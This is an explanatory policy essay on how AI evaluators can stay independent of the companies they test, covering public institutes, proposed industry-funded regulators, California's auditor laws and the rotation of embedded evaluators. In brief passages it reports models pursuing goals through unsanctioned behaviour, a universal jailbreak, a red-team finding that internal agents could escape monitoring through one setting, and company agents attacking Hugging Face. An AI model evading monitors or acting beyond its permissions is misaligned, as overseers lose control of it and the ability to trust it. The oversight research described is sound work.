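Most government AI evaluators also lack the nuclear inspectors' right of entry. The British and American bodies that test the most advanced models need the companies' permission, while the European Union's AI Office can demand access by law. The American body has moved closer to the White House and stopped publishing its results. In 2026, officials, executives and academics proposed a new US regulator that the industry would fund, but the federal plan stalled in the summer. California passed laws that year on who may audit AI systems.

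### Three public bodies

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department and has no statutory power to make companies provide their models. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Some of its leaders came from companies whose models it tests. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI.

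The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The head of the center's parent institute has been acting director since then.

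A House committee advanced a bill in June to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Writing it into law would make it harder for an administration to rename, redirect or close the centre.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers under the AI Act. It can demand documents about a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself and request access, even to the source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

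| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of | Science and technology department | Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Can it demand a model? | No | No | Yes |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million | Within the Commission's budget |
| Main limit on leavers | Wait of up to 2 years for some | 1-year contact ban for the best paid | Commission can object to new jobs for 2 years |

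A scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI providers, advises the AI Office. The panel can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model and ask the Commission to demand information from the company. This protects against political reluctance as well as capture, because people outside the Commission can put a warning on record. But the office decides whether to act on it. The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the office's powers are weakest for models that companies use only internally.

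None of the three can match what AI companies pay. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. The UK institute advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000 in 2025, and the main US federal pay scale has a maximum just under $200,000. The AI Office hired its first technology specialists on a contract-staff scale that pays even less. At Thomas's figure, ten engineers would use up the US centre's whole budget. The pay gap is also far wider than the one that seems to have influenced patent examiners, whose pay might have doubled at most.

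Staff at all three bodies follow general rules for public employees. One American rule, stricter than anything in the evaluators' AEF-1 standard, makes it a crime for federal officials to knowingly take part in a matter that affects the finances of a company with which they are negotiating a job. If the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic had worked for the government, this rule would have barred them from working on the report on that company. However, most American government testers could still leave to join a company whose models they had just tested.

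### Testing by permission

Companies currently grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Its three authors include former AI chiefs from the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A government institute that lost access would struggle to justify its budget, so it has some of the same reasons to avoid offending a company as a private evaluator does.

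A government, however, has more to bargain with. A company that shut out the British institute would lose free testing by specialists and annoy a government that could pass a law. It would also have to explain the decision to customers who had come to expect such tests.

The British institute has published findings unfavourable to AI companies. It received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably gets round a model's safeguards) and published the result (Gadinis, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). The law professor Kevin Frazier cites other tests by the institute, in which advanced models sometimes pursued long-term goals through unsanctioned behaviour (abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026).

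These examples suggest that voluntary access can produce criticism. But a jailbreak is among the easier findings for a company to accept, because the company gets a chance to fix the problem. The institute would find it harder to report that a company had ignored its own staff's warnings, or that a model was unfit for release. Readers also cannot tell from published reports what the institute chose not to test or agreed to leave out. The institute could help them judge this by listing the access that each company refused, as Transluce plans to do at OpenAI.

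The US centre's output has changed much more. It stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. AI companies may have wanted the reports to stop, but there is no direct evidence that they did, and by then OpenAI had publicly asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Other possible explanations are that the centre was losing staff, that it had no permanent head, and that the White House had ordered a new testing process whose results would be secret.

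### The White House's voluntary framework

President Trump ordered the new process on 2 June 2026. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, describes a classified set of tests and a voluntary framework. The tests measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and determine whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The framework lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

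The NSA, an intelligence agency, runs the classified tests, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm. The agency is a good choice in that it knows a great deal about cyberattacks and does not depend on AI companies for its money or reputation, but the public will not be able to check its work. Tests of hacking ability also reveal little about whether a model deceives its developers.

Outsiders cannot check the framework either. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish it and would share it only with companies that might take part. Officials finished it by the order's deadline in early August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Regulators often consult the firms they will oversee, which know things the officials do not, but normally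 anyone can compare the draft with the final rule and see what the firms obtained.

Events that summer made the review seem less voluntary. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's moves excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg. The government had a great deal of power over the companies but no published standard for using it. A company deciding whether to join the review would presumably keep these events in mind.

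On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). OpenAI says its pilots with outside evaluators fulfil commitments under this accord.

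According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026), the accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. The administration also has not explained how it will monitor compliance. A company could therefore hire an auditor, receive a damning report and withhold it without violating the accord.

Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. In early October he gave the AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton's task force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so its report should arrive around early February 2027.

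### Answering to politicians

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked leaders of the US centre to report informally to one of its own offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. ABC News carried the story on 8 November. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

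The centre had stopped publishing by August, so a request made in the autumn is unlikely to be the reason it stopped. The request could still affect what the centre publishes next. If a tester finds a serious fault in a model the president has praised, the White House office may hear about it before the public does. The tester could feel pressure over the finding even if nobody in that office orders a change.

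Companies can also influence an evaluator through donations to politicians, as GAO warned about banks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee, according to The Straits Times. The donation evidently did not exempt OpenAI from scrutiny, since the company had to change Sol the following year. But a tester at the Commerce Department would know about the donation, and a rule on testers' financial conflicts would not cover it.

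Political pressure can make findings harsher as well as more lenient. An administration quarrelling with one company may want proof that the company's models are dangerous, while an administration worried about Chinese competition may want all American models approved quickly. Rotating the testers would not help in either case, because their successors would answer to the same officials.

American law used to offer some protection by making it hard for a president to fire the heads of certain agencies. The Supreme Court removed most of that protection in June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. Congress could still create an AI agency and call it independent, but the president could dismiss its leaders for an unwelcome finding.

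The British and European bodies are exposed to politics too. In February 2025, ministers changed the UK institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An elected government may set such priorities, and this one did so openly. But a government that decides what its testers look for can avoid some unwelcome findings without having to suppress them. The European Commission wants AI investment and good trade relations with the United States, and a large fine on an American company could damage both. The scientific panel's members have less to lose than the Commission by raising an alarm, so the panel matters more than its advisory role might suggest.

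### An industry-funded regulator

The leading American proposal would create a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers. The brokers pay for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. The electricity grid and futures trading have similar bodies. Lawyers call these bodies self-regulatory organisations, although a federal agency has to approve their rules.

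Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version on 14 July. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required for releasing a model in the United States. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. It was unclear how the government would fund this regulator or what tests the regulator would use. Satya Nadella, Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised Hassabis's plan. Their support makes the plan easier to carry out, but it is also a reason to read the details carefully.

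Supporters mainly argue that such a body could be fast and expert. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) points out that AI changes much faster than federal agencies can write rules. Thomas, who proposed the idea in April, adds that Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million, but a private body could pay that much. Its examiners would have much less to gain by leaving for an AI company. They would also work for the regulator, unlike the Boeing employees who approved the 737 MAX for the FAA.

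Thomas gives the most detailed design. Membership would be compulsory for developers who train models with at least 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold only a handful of models now exceed. The supervising agency would set the threshold because existing members would want one that favors them. This is a sensible precaution against the kind of capture Stigler described.

The body's technical staff would draft the rules, with help from employees on loan from member companies. A separate enforcement staff would audit a company's whole process, including models it uses only internally. If the body failed to write a rule that its supervisor had requested, the supervisor could write one itself. Thomas also expects members to want enforcement against their rivals. That may be true when a rule costs one company little and another a lot. But because the body would have only a few members, they could just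 as easily agree not to push for enforcement against one another.

### Who pays and who sits on the board

The Council on Foreign Relations authors think a FINRA-style body could be reasonable but list five problems its designers would have to solve:

- **Independence.** Companies that fund their own evaluators resemble the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Public members can outnumber industry members on the board and still develop conflicts of interest over time.
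- **National security.** The body would hold unreleased models from every leading company, making it a prime target for spies. If intelligence agencies took control of it to protect those secrets, it would lose much of its value as a public watchdog.
- **Legitimacy.** Allied governments may not accept standards from an American body that the industry funds. The public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
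- **Access and talent.** Without guaranteed access, the body could evaluate only what companies let it see, and most of the people able to do the work are in the private sector.
- **Measurement.** There is no settled science of testing these models, and a certificate can go out of date when a company changes the model.

Their main condition for independence is that three functions be structured and funded separately. One organisation would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, using no money from AI companies. The companies could pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through an existing engineering body such as MLCommons. The third function, evaluation, would be separate from both.

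Thomas would instead fund the whole body through a compulsory charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The law would set upper and lower limits on the charge. Like the central pool that paid pollution auditors in Gujarat, the charge would prevent a company from withholding money after a bad report. The rule in the Council on Foreign Relations proposal is stricter, but neutral money is hard to find. Congress gives the existing centre only $10 million a year, and the charities that fund evaluators have interests of their own. A compulsory charge seems the better way to pay for testing, while the stricter rule is probably affordable for writing standards, which requires fewer people and much less computing.

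The composition of the board is a more serious weakness in Thomas's plan. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and Thomas wants a similar majority of independents. But each new independent would need the support of majorities of both the industry governors and the sitting independents. On a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could therefore block a candidate. Thomas wants independents whom the industry respects, but this rule would also let the industry exclude people it merely fears. The supervisor could veto candidates too, so a nominee would have to be acceptable to both the companies and the administration.

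Thomas expects the board to be independent of politics because the president could not remove its members. The supervisor would still have to approve the body's rules and budget. This is partly a constitutional requirement, because courts do not let private groups make binding rules without government approval. If Congress gave the board more freedom from politicians, the body's legal position would be weaker. FINRA's history also suggests that the board's independence might not last. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how the SEC gradually took control of self-regulatory organisations, partly through informal pressure. An AI body could lose its independence in the same way under a president who took a close interest in its findings.

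### Objections to self-regulation

In the Roosevelt Institute article *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. Steele worries about rules that entrench a few existing companies and their investors at the public's expense. This concern applies to Thomas's plan despite its precautions, because the largest developers would elect governors and lend the experts who help draft the rules.

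In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler of the Brookings Institution also argues that AI companies' decisions should serve the public interest. A 2024 Brookings article called for enforceable standards that apply to everyone, warning that without them some companies would neglect safety and leave society to bear the consequences. A federally supervised body with compulsory membership would partly meet that demand, since its rules would bind every member. It would not settle who decides how much risk the public should accept. Engineers can estimate the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon, but they have no special authority to decide what chance is tolerable.

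In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026), also Brookings contributors, call for legislation that gives civil society and the people affected by AI a say. Thomas agrees that a full version of the FINRA plan needs a law. He suggests that in the meantime the president could sponsor a voluntary body under existing emergency powers and make federal contracts depend on its standards.

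The administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation and circulated it internally. By late August the effort had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The September accord, which the companies can ignore without penalty, went ahead instead.

### Independent standards and California's auditors

Gadinis would rather keep the president out of the process by separating standard-setting from government, as accountants did. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up an international committee to write accounting standards. The SEC later refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it became more independent. A board replaced the committee in 2001, and its members worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group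 of public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

This design is more independent than Thomas's board because neither the firms nor any single government chooses the people who write the rules. But the accountants took nearly 30 years to give up control, and did so only after a regulator threatened to reject the standards. AI companies would need similar pressure. Good standards are also not enough. Enron's auditor was supposed to apply standards from an independent American board, but it also wanted to keep a valuable client.

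Gadinis therefore also wants a corps of auditors to check that companies follow the standards, and California has begun to organise one. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, CalMatters). SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ AI evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Since January, California has also required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days.

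California has not yet decided whether to require embedded evaluators to audit the most powerful AI systems. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether to require this, and whether to define an adequate audit. The definition is at least as important as the requirement, because without it a company could comply with a cheap and superficial audit, as many factories did in Gujarat. Johnson says conflicts of interest are among the problems the state is still grappling with. A registry can exclude unqualified evaluators, but if companies may pick anyone on it, they can still look for the most lenient. The state could prevent this by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a common fund.

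The EU is asking some of the same questions. On 27 November the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long evaluators should stay, what they may publish and on what grounds a company may delay or redact their reports. It also asks whether a regulator should grade evaluators. An official grade would give evaluators a reputation that did not depend on a company inviting them back.

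Unlike the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, the call also raises two possible safeguards, cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators. The AI Office particularly wants proposals from people who have done embedded evaluations or plan to do them soon. They know the practical problems best, but they would be subject to any limit on their tours or later jobs, so the office should also hear from people who have managed rotation in banking, auditing or nuclear safety.

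## What the cases share, and how rotation could work for AI oversight

In nearly every case so far, overseers learned about a firm through the same contact that drew them close to it.

| Overseer | Source of expertise | Source of closeness | Main safeguard | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve examiners | Years on one bank's team | Daily dealings with managers | Team lead moves after 5 years | The lead's knowledge of the bank |
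| Nuclear resident inspectors | A permanent office at the plant | Daily contact, living nearby | 10-year limit on a tour | Family moves, vacancies |
| US company auditors | Auditing the same client every year | The client's fee, long acquaintance | New lead partner after 5 years | Extra hours while the partner learns |
| Gujarat pollution auditors | Technical training | The factory chose and paid them | Random assignment, central pay, repeat checks | Higher fees, a second set of measurements |
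| FAA staff overseeing Boeing | Boeing's own engineers | Boeing employs those engineers | Compulsory disclosure, FAA approval of delegates | More expert staff at the FAA |
| Officials who may join the industry | Work in the industry or on its cases | Hope of a job | One-year cooling-off period | Very few lost recruits, by one estimate |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Earlier AI jobs, access to staff and systems | Hope of another invitation | Several groups at once, published terms | Time from a small pool of experts |
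| Government AI institutes | Staff hired from AI companies | Need for the companies' permission | Public-service conflict rules | Not measured |

An agency can choose and pay inspectors itself without losing any knowledge, because a pollution auditor learned nothing about a factory from being paid by it. Rotation does lose knowledge, since an examiner who stops visiting a bank learns less about it. This is a good reason to start by changing who chooses and pays inspectors.

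Research from other fields supports this. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed studies of audits in many industries for lessons about AI. It found strong evidence that auditors go easier on clients who choose and pay them, and on clients they know well. Car owners, for example, tend to abandon emissions testers who fail their vehicles. But it called the evidence on compulsory rotation as a remedy "more mixed". Only two of the 13 audit systems it compared required rotation, those for US company accounts and California's greenhouse gas reports. In both, the audited company chooses and pays a private auditor, so rotation partly makes up for a bad payment arrangement.

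Most tour limits also apply only to the people who deal with a firm every day, but officials at NRC headquarters and senior managers at the FAA made several of the worst decisions.

Keeping inspectors at a distance also has a drawback. Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, summarises research in which on-site examinations and proximity made supervisors' ratings of banks more informative. Food inspectors may also gain expertise from frequent visits to a plant, though Raji and colleagues cite evidence that such visits make social pressure and even bribery more likely.

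### How long a tour should be

Regulators have set limits of three, five, seven and ten years without measuring either side of this trade-off. The calculation below is only an illustration, but it shows what they would need to measure.

Suppose an inspector's knowledge of a firm grows evenly from zero to full over *L* years and then stays there. While learning, the inspector loses the equivalent of *L*/2 years of full knowledge. A tour of *T* years spreads that loss over its whole length, so if *T* is at least *L*, average knowledge is

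1 − *L*/(2*T*).

Let *L* be 1.5 years, the time one OCC examiner needed to understand JPMorgan. Average knowledge is then 0.63 over a two-year tour, 0.85 over five years and 0.89 over seven. A four-month posting ends well before the examiner has finished learning, so the average is only 0.11.

The timing of departures matters as much as the length of tours. If five people each serve five years and one leaves every year, the team's average knowledge moves between 0.73, just after a newcomer arrives, and 0.93, just before the next change. If all five leave together, the average drops to zero and is only 0.5 nine months later. The new team at JPMorgan had been in place for about that long when the London Whale story broke.

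Now suppose the inspector also loses a fraction *d* of their independence each year. The average loss over the tour is *dT*/2, and the overall value of the tour is

1 − *L*/(2*T*) − *dT*/2.

A longer tour reduces the loss of knowledge but increases the loss of independence. The best length is where the two losses are equal, at *T* = √(*L*/*d*). If *d* is 0.06, this is √25, or five years. A regulator can also use the formula to find what value of *d* would justify a given limit. Seven years is best if *d* is about 0.03, and ten years if it is 0.015.

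The exact limit matters less than the arguments about it suggest. With *d* at 0.06, a five-year tour has a value of 0.70, compared with 0.69 for four years, 0.68 for seven and only 0.57 for two. An agency loses little if it sets the limit slightly wrong, but it loses a lot if tours are very short or it replaces a whole team at once.

Nobody has measured *d*. The studies of factory audits and medical device inspections found effects of familiarity, but they counted visits rather than years, and the recall figures do not separate the effects of lost independence from those of gained knowledge. Independence may also fade unevenly. If an inspector lost most of it in the first few months, or all of it on the day a job offer arrived, a tour limit would do little good.

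The model also leaves out the fresh look that a newcomer brings. It leaves out handovers and experience at other firms too, both of which would shorten *L* and favour shorter tours. And it subtracts one loss from the other, although an inspector who knows everything but reports nothing is useless. Multiplying knowledge by independence would capture this, but would shorten the best tour only from 5 years to 4.9.

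### What is different about AI companies

Evaluators would have few leading AI companies to rotate among. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Having only four companies does not by itself rule out rotation. An evaluator who spent two years at each would return to the first after six years away, a longer break than American audit partners have to take.

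A bigger difficulty is that the four compete directly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for placing evaluators inside AI companies. It warns that these evaluators will learn more than they read in documents. For example, an evaluator might learn how a company's engineers make an AI agent work better, and rules against taking documents home can't protect that knowledge. The paper suggests a cooling-off period before an evaluator may take a job with a competitor, but rotation would send the evaluator to that competitor as part of the work.

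A six-month gap between companies would help protect technical secrets, which lose value quickly. But with two-year tours, it would keep scarce experts out of the companies a fifth of the time. Evaluators could spend the gap reviewing colleagues' reports. Companies already accept a similar risk from their own staff, who may be able to move directly to a rival. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators under strict enough terms could in some respects be safer than staff.

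There are few experts to rotate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated in January that the specialised organisations testing frontier AI for safety, including government institutes, had only a few hundred full-time staff between them, with roughly 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. The six people Apollo is sending to OpenAI would be about a third of a staff that size, so it could hardly replace them all every few months. The organisations also specialise, for example Apollo in deception and SecureBio in biological risks, so one cannot simply take over another's work.

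What evaluators know also goes out of date faster than in banking or nuclear power. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as a company changes its models and the software around them. Suppose an evaluator learns one-eighteenth of what there is to know each month, as before, but a tenth of what they know becomes obsolete each month. Their knowledge never rises above about 56%, and they get most of the way to that limit in two years. Each change of evaluator then means losing the equivalent of a little over five months of full knowledge, compared with nine in the original model. With *d* still at 0.06, the best tour length falls from five years to just under four.

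Some things change more slowly. Brundage and colleagues would leave the fastest-changing things, such as a system's configuration, to automatic monitoring, and examine governance and safety culture in depth once or twice a year. An evaluator's most durable knowledge is therefore about people and procedures, such as which manager tends to dismiss warnings. Unfortunately, this knowledge also takes the most personal contact to acquire.

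Short postings can still be worthwhile. As Charnock and colleagues describe, one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. The employee found several unknown weaknesses, including one that let agents escape monitoring if someone changed a single setting. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In the model, average knowledge over those three weeks would be only 0.02, so the model is a poor guide to narrow technical tests, which depend mostly on general skill. It should be a better guide to reviews of whether managers act on what the monitoring finds.

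Even a simple investigation can take longer than planned. METR and another group, Redwood Research, expected to spend two days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face. They needed six, because early drafts of their report raised questions they had to go back and settle.

Finally, an evaluator who moves between companies stays in the same professional circle. The forum post *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* places the best-known evaluation groups in a single "social cluster" of people worried about the risks of superintelligence. Bak-Coleman notes, for example, that a METR board member who used to be its chief operating officer had also been a founding adviser at Transluce. A company that replaced METR with Transluce would therefore be hiring an evaluator with ties to the previous one.

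A comment on the same post replies that critics should object to specific decisions rather than infer harm from who knows whom. This is fair to the individuals, but if everyone in the circle shared a blind spot, they would all make the same bad decision, and it would not stand out as any one person's mistake.

Each team could include someone from outside the field, such as a former bank examiner, who would not understand the models but would know how firms behave when they have something to hide. Researchers who never enter the companies can also help. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks for embedded evaluation to complement, not replace, wider access for independent researchers.

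### Proposals for rotating AI auditors

Raji and colleagues raised the idea in 2022, when most AI audits concerned bias in areas such as hiring and advertising. They wanted a board modelled on the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors, with the power to decide whether to make rotation compulsory. They did not suggest how long an auditor's tour should last, but pointed out that an auditor might need significant time just to understand how a large platform handles data for housing adverts.

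Brundage and colleagues also want a body like the PCAOB to supervise AI auditors. To protect independence, they recommend public registers of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and AI companies.

Charnock and colleagues made the most recent detailed proposal, in September 2026. They suggest that evaluators could rotate between successive reviews of a company, as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors do between postings. They acknowledge that this would interrupt the work and require more evaluators than may exist. Where there are too few, colleagues from the same organisation who do not work inside the company could periodically review the findings. Rotation is an option in their plan, but the minimum terms they recommend do not include it.

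It also fits awkwardly with the rest of the plan. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present continuously, partly to build up knowledge of a company's systems. A continuous assessment has no successive reviews to rotate between, so somebody would have to set a fixed tour length. Three years would be a sensible first limit. It is a little shorter than the calculation suggests, but the loss is small and regulators would learn sooner whether the limit works.

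The reviews by outside colleagues could also produce a first estimate of *d*. Every quarter, the embedded evaluator and a colleague who has never worked at the company could rate the seriousness of the same findings, using the same file. If the evaluator's ratings became steadily milder relative to the colleague's, that would suggest fading independence. It would not be proof, because the evaluator might have learned good reasons for the milder view, but the two could discuss the cases where they differed most.

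### Comparing the designs

Staggered tours are the simplest design to recommend. A group could keep six people at a company for three years each and replace two of them every year, so newcomers would always have four experienced colleagues to ask. None of OpenAI's first assessors works this way. All six people in Apollo's pilot are due to leave when it ends, and if a different group replaced them, it would start from nothing. The main objection is that the four who stay also pass on their opinions. If they have decided that an alarm is harmless, the newcomers will probably believe them.

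Another option is to keep specialists permanently and rotate only the person in charge. Brundage and colleagues describe a suitable structure, in which a lead auditor takes responsibility for the scope and conclusions while specialist subcontractors do much of the technical work. Someone who had recently left an AI company could join as a specialist with a narrow task but could not lead. Power could then pass to the specialists who stay, because a new lead who cannot check their work has to accept it. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead could become a front for a subcontractor, and suggest making leads sign the findings. Leads would then have a reason to question the specialists, but might still lack the knowledge to judge their answers. It would be safer for the evaluation group to employ the specialists permanently but move them between companies.

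Cross-company reviews would be the equivalent of the Federal Reserve's horizontal examinations, and METR has already done something similar. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, it sent the four developers a detailed questionnaire on their models' capabilities, internal use of AI and monitoring, and their answers included unpublished information. Such reviews need few people and build general expertise, and a company with unusually weak monitoring would stand out. But the reviewers would see every competitor's secrets within a few months. Companies would be tempted to show them only what they would not mind a rival knowing, which would make the reviews shallow. A compromise is to have a different team run the same test at each company and let a central group see only the results.

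Written handovers cost the least. A departing evaluator could fill in a template like the Federal Reserve's, with space added for requests for access that the company refused and suspicions the evaluator could not confirm. The suspicions would be the hardest to get evaluators to write down. Evaluators will often work on company laptops, under rules about which notes may leave the building. Courts can also demand such records. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An evaluator who expects the company or a judge to read the file will leave out anything speculative. Charnock and colleagues mention holding notes in escrow with a neutral third party. If successors could read these notes but the company could not, evaluators would have one less reason to hold back, although a court might still obtain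 them.

The design with the best evidence has a third party assign and pay the evaluators, as in the Gujarat experiment, where false reports fell by about 80%. AI companies mostly still choose their own evaluators. Even under Illinois's SB 315, an AI safety law that requires annual audits, the developer hires the auditor. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the group generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate until better arrangements exist. Apollo also refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates.

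Other professions limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, typically to 10 or 15%. Such a limit would be hard to apply to AI auditing, because an auditor whose only clients were four AI companies paying equal fees would get 25% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay instead of the AI companies. They do not choose between these options, because there is little evidence on how well they work. Insurers would want accurate estimates of the losses they cover, but would have less interest in harms nobody can claim for.

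Assignment is harder to arrange than payment. In Gujarat, the regulator could choose at random because many engineers could measure a chimney's smoke. Only a few groups can assess a frontier model, and a random draw might send an expert in biological risks to examine a monitoring system. The assigning body would need to understand the work well enough to match people to it, and would need legal power to make companies admit them.

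Companies could do part of this without a new law. They could pay into a common fund and agree in advance to admit any group on a published list. For each task, the fund's managers would choose among the qualified groups. A company could still refuse the group they chose, but only publicly and before the evaluators had found anything.
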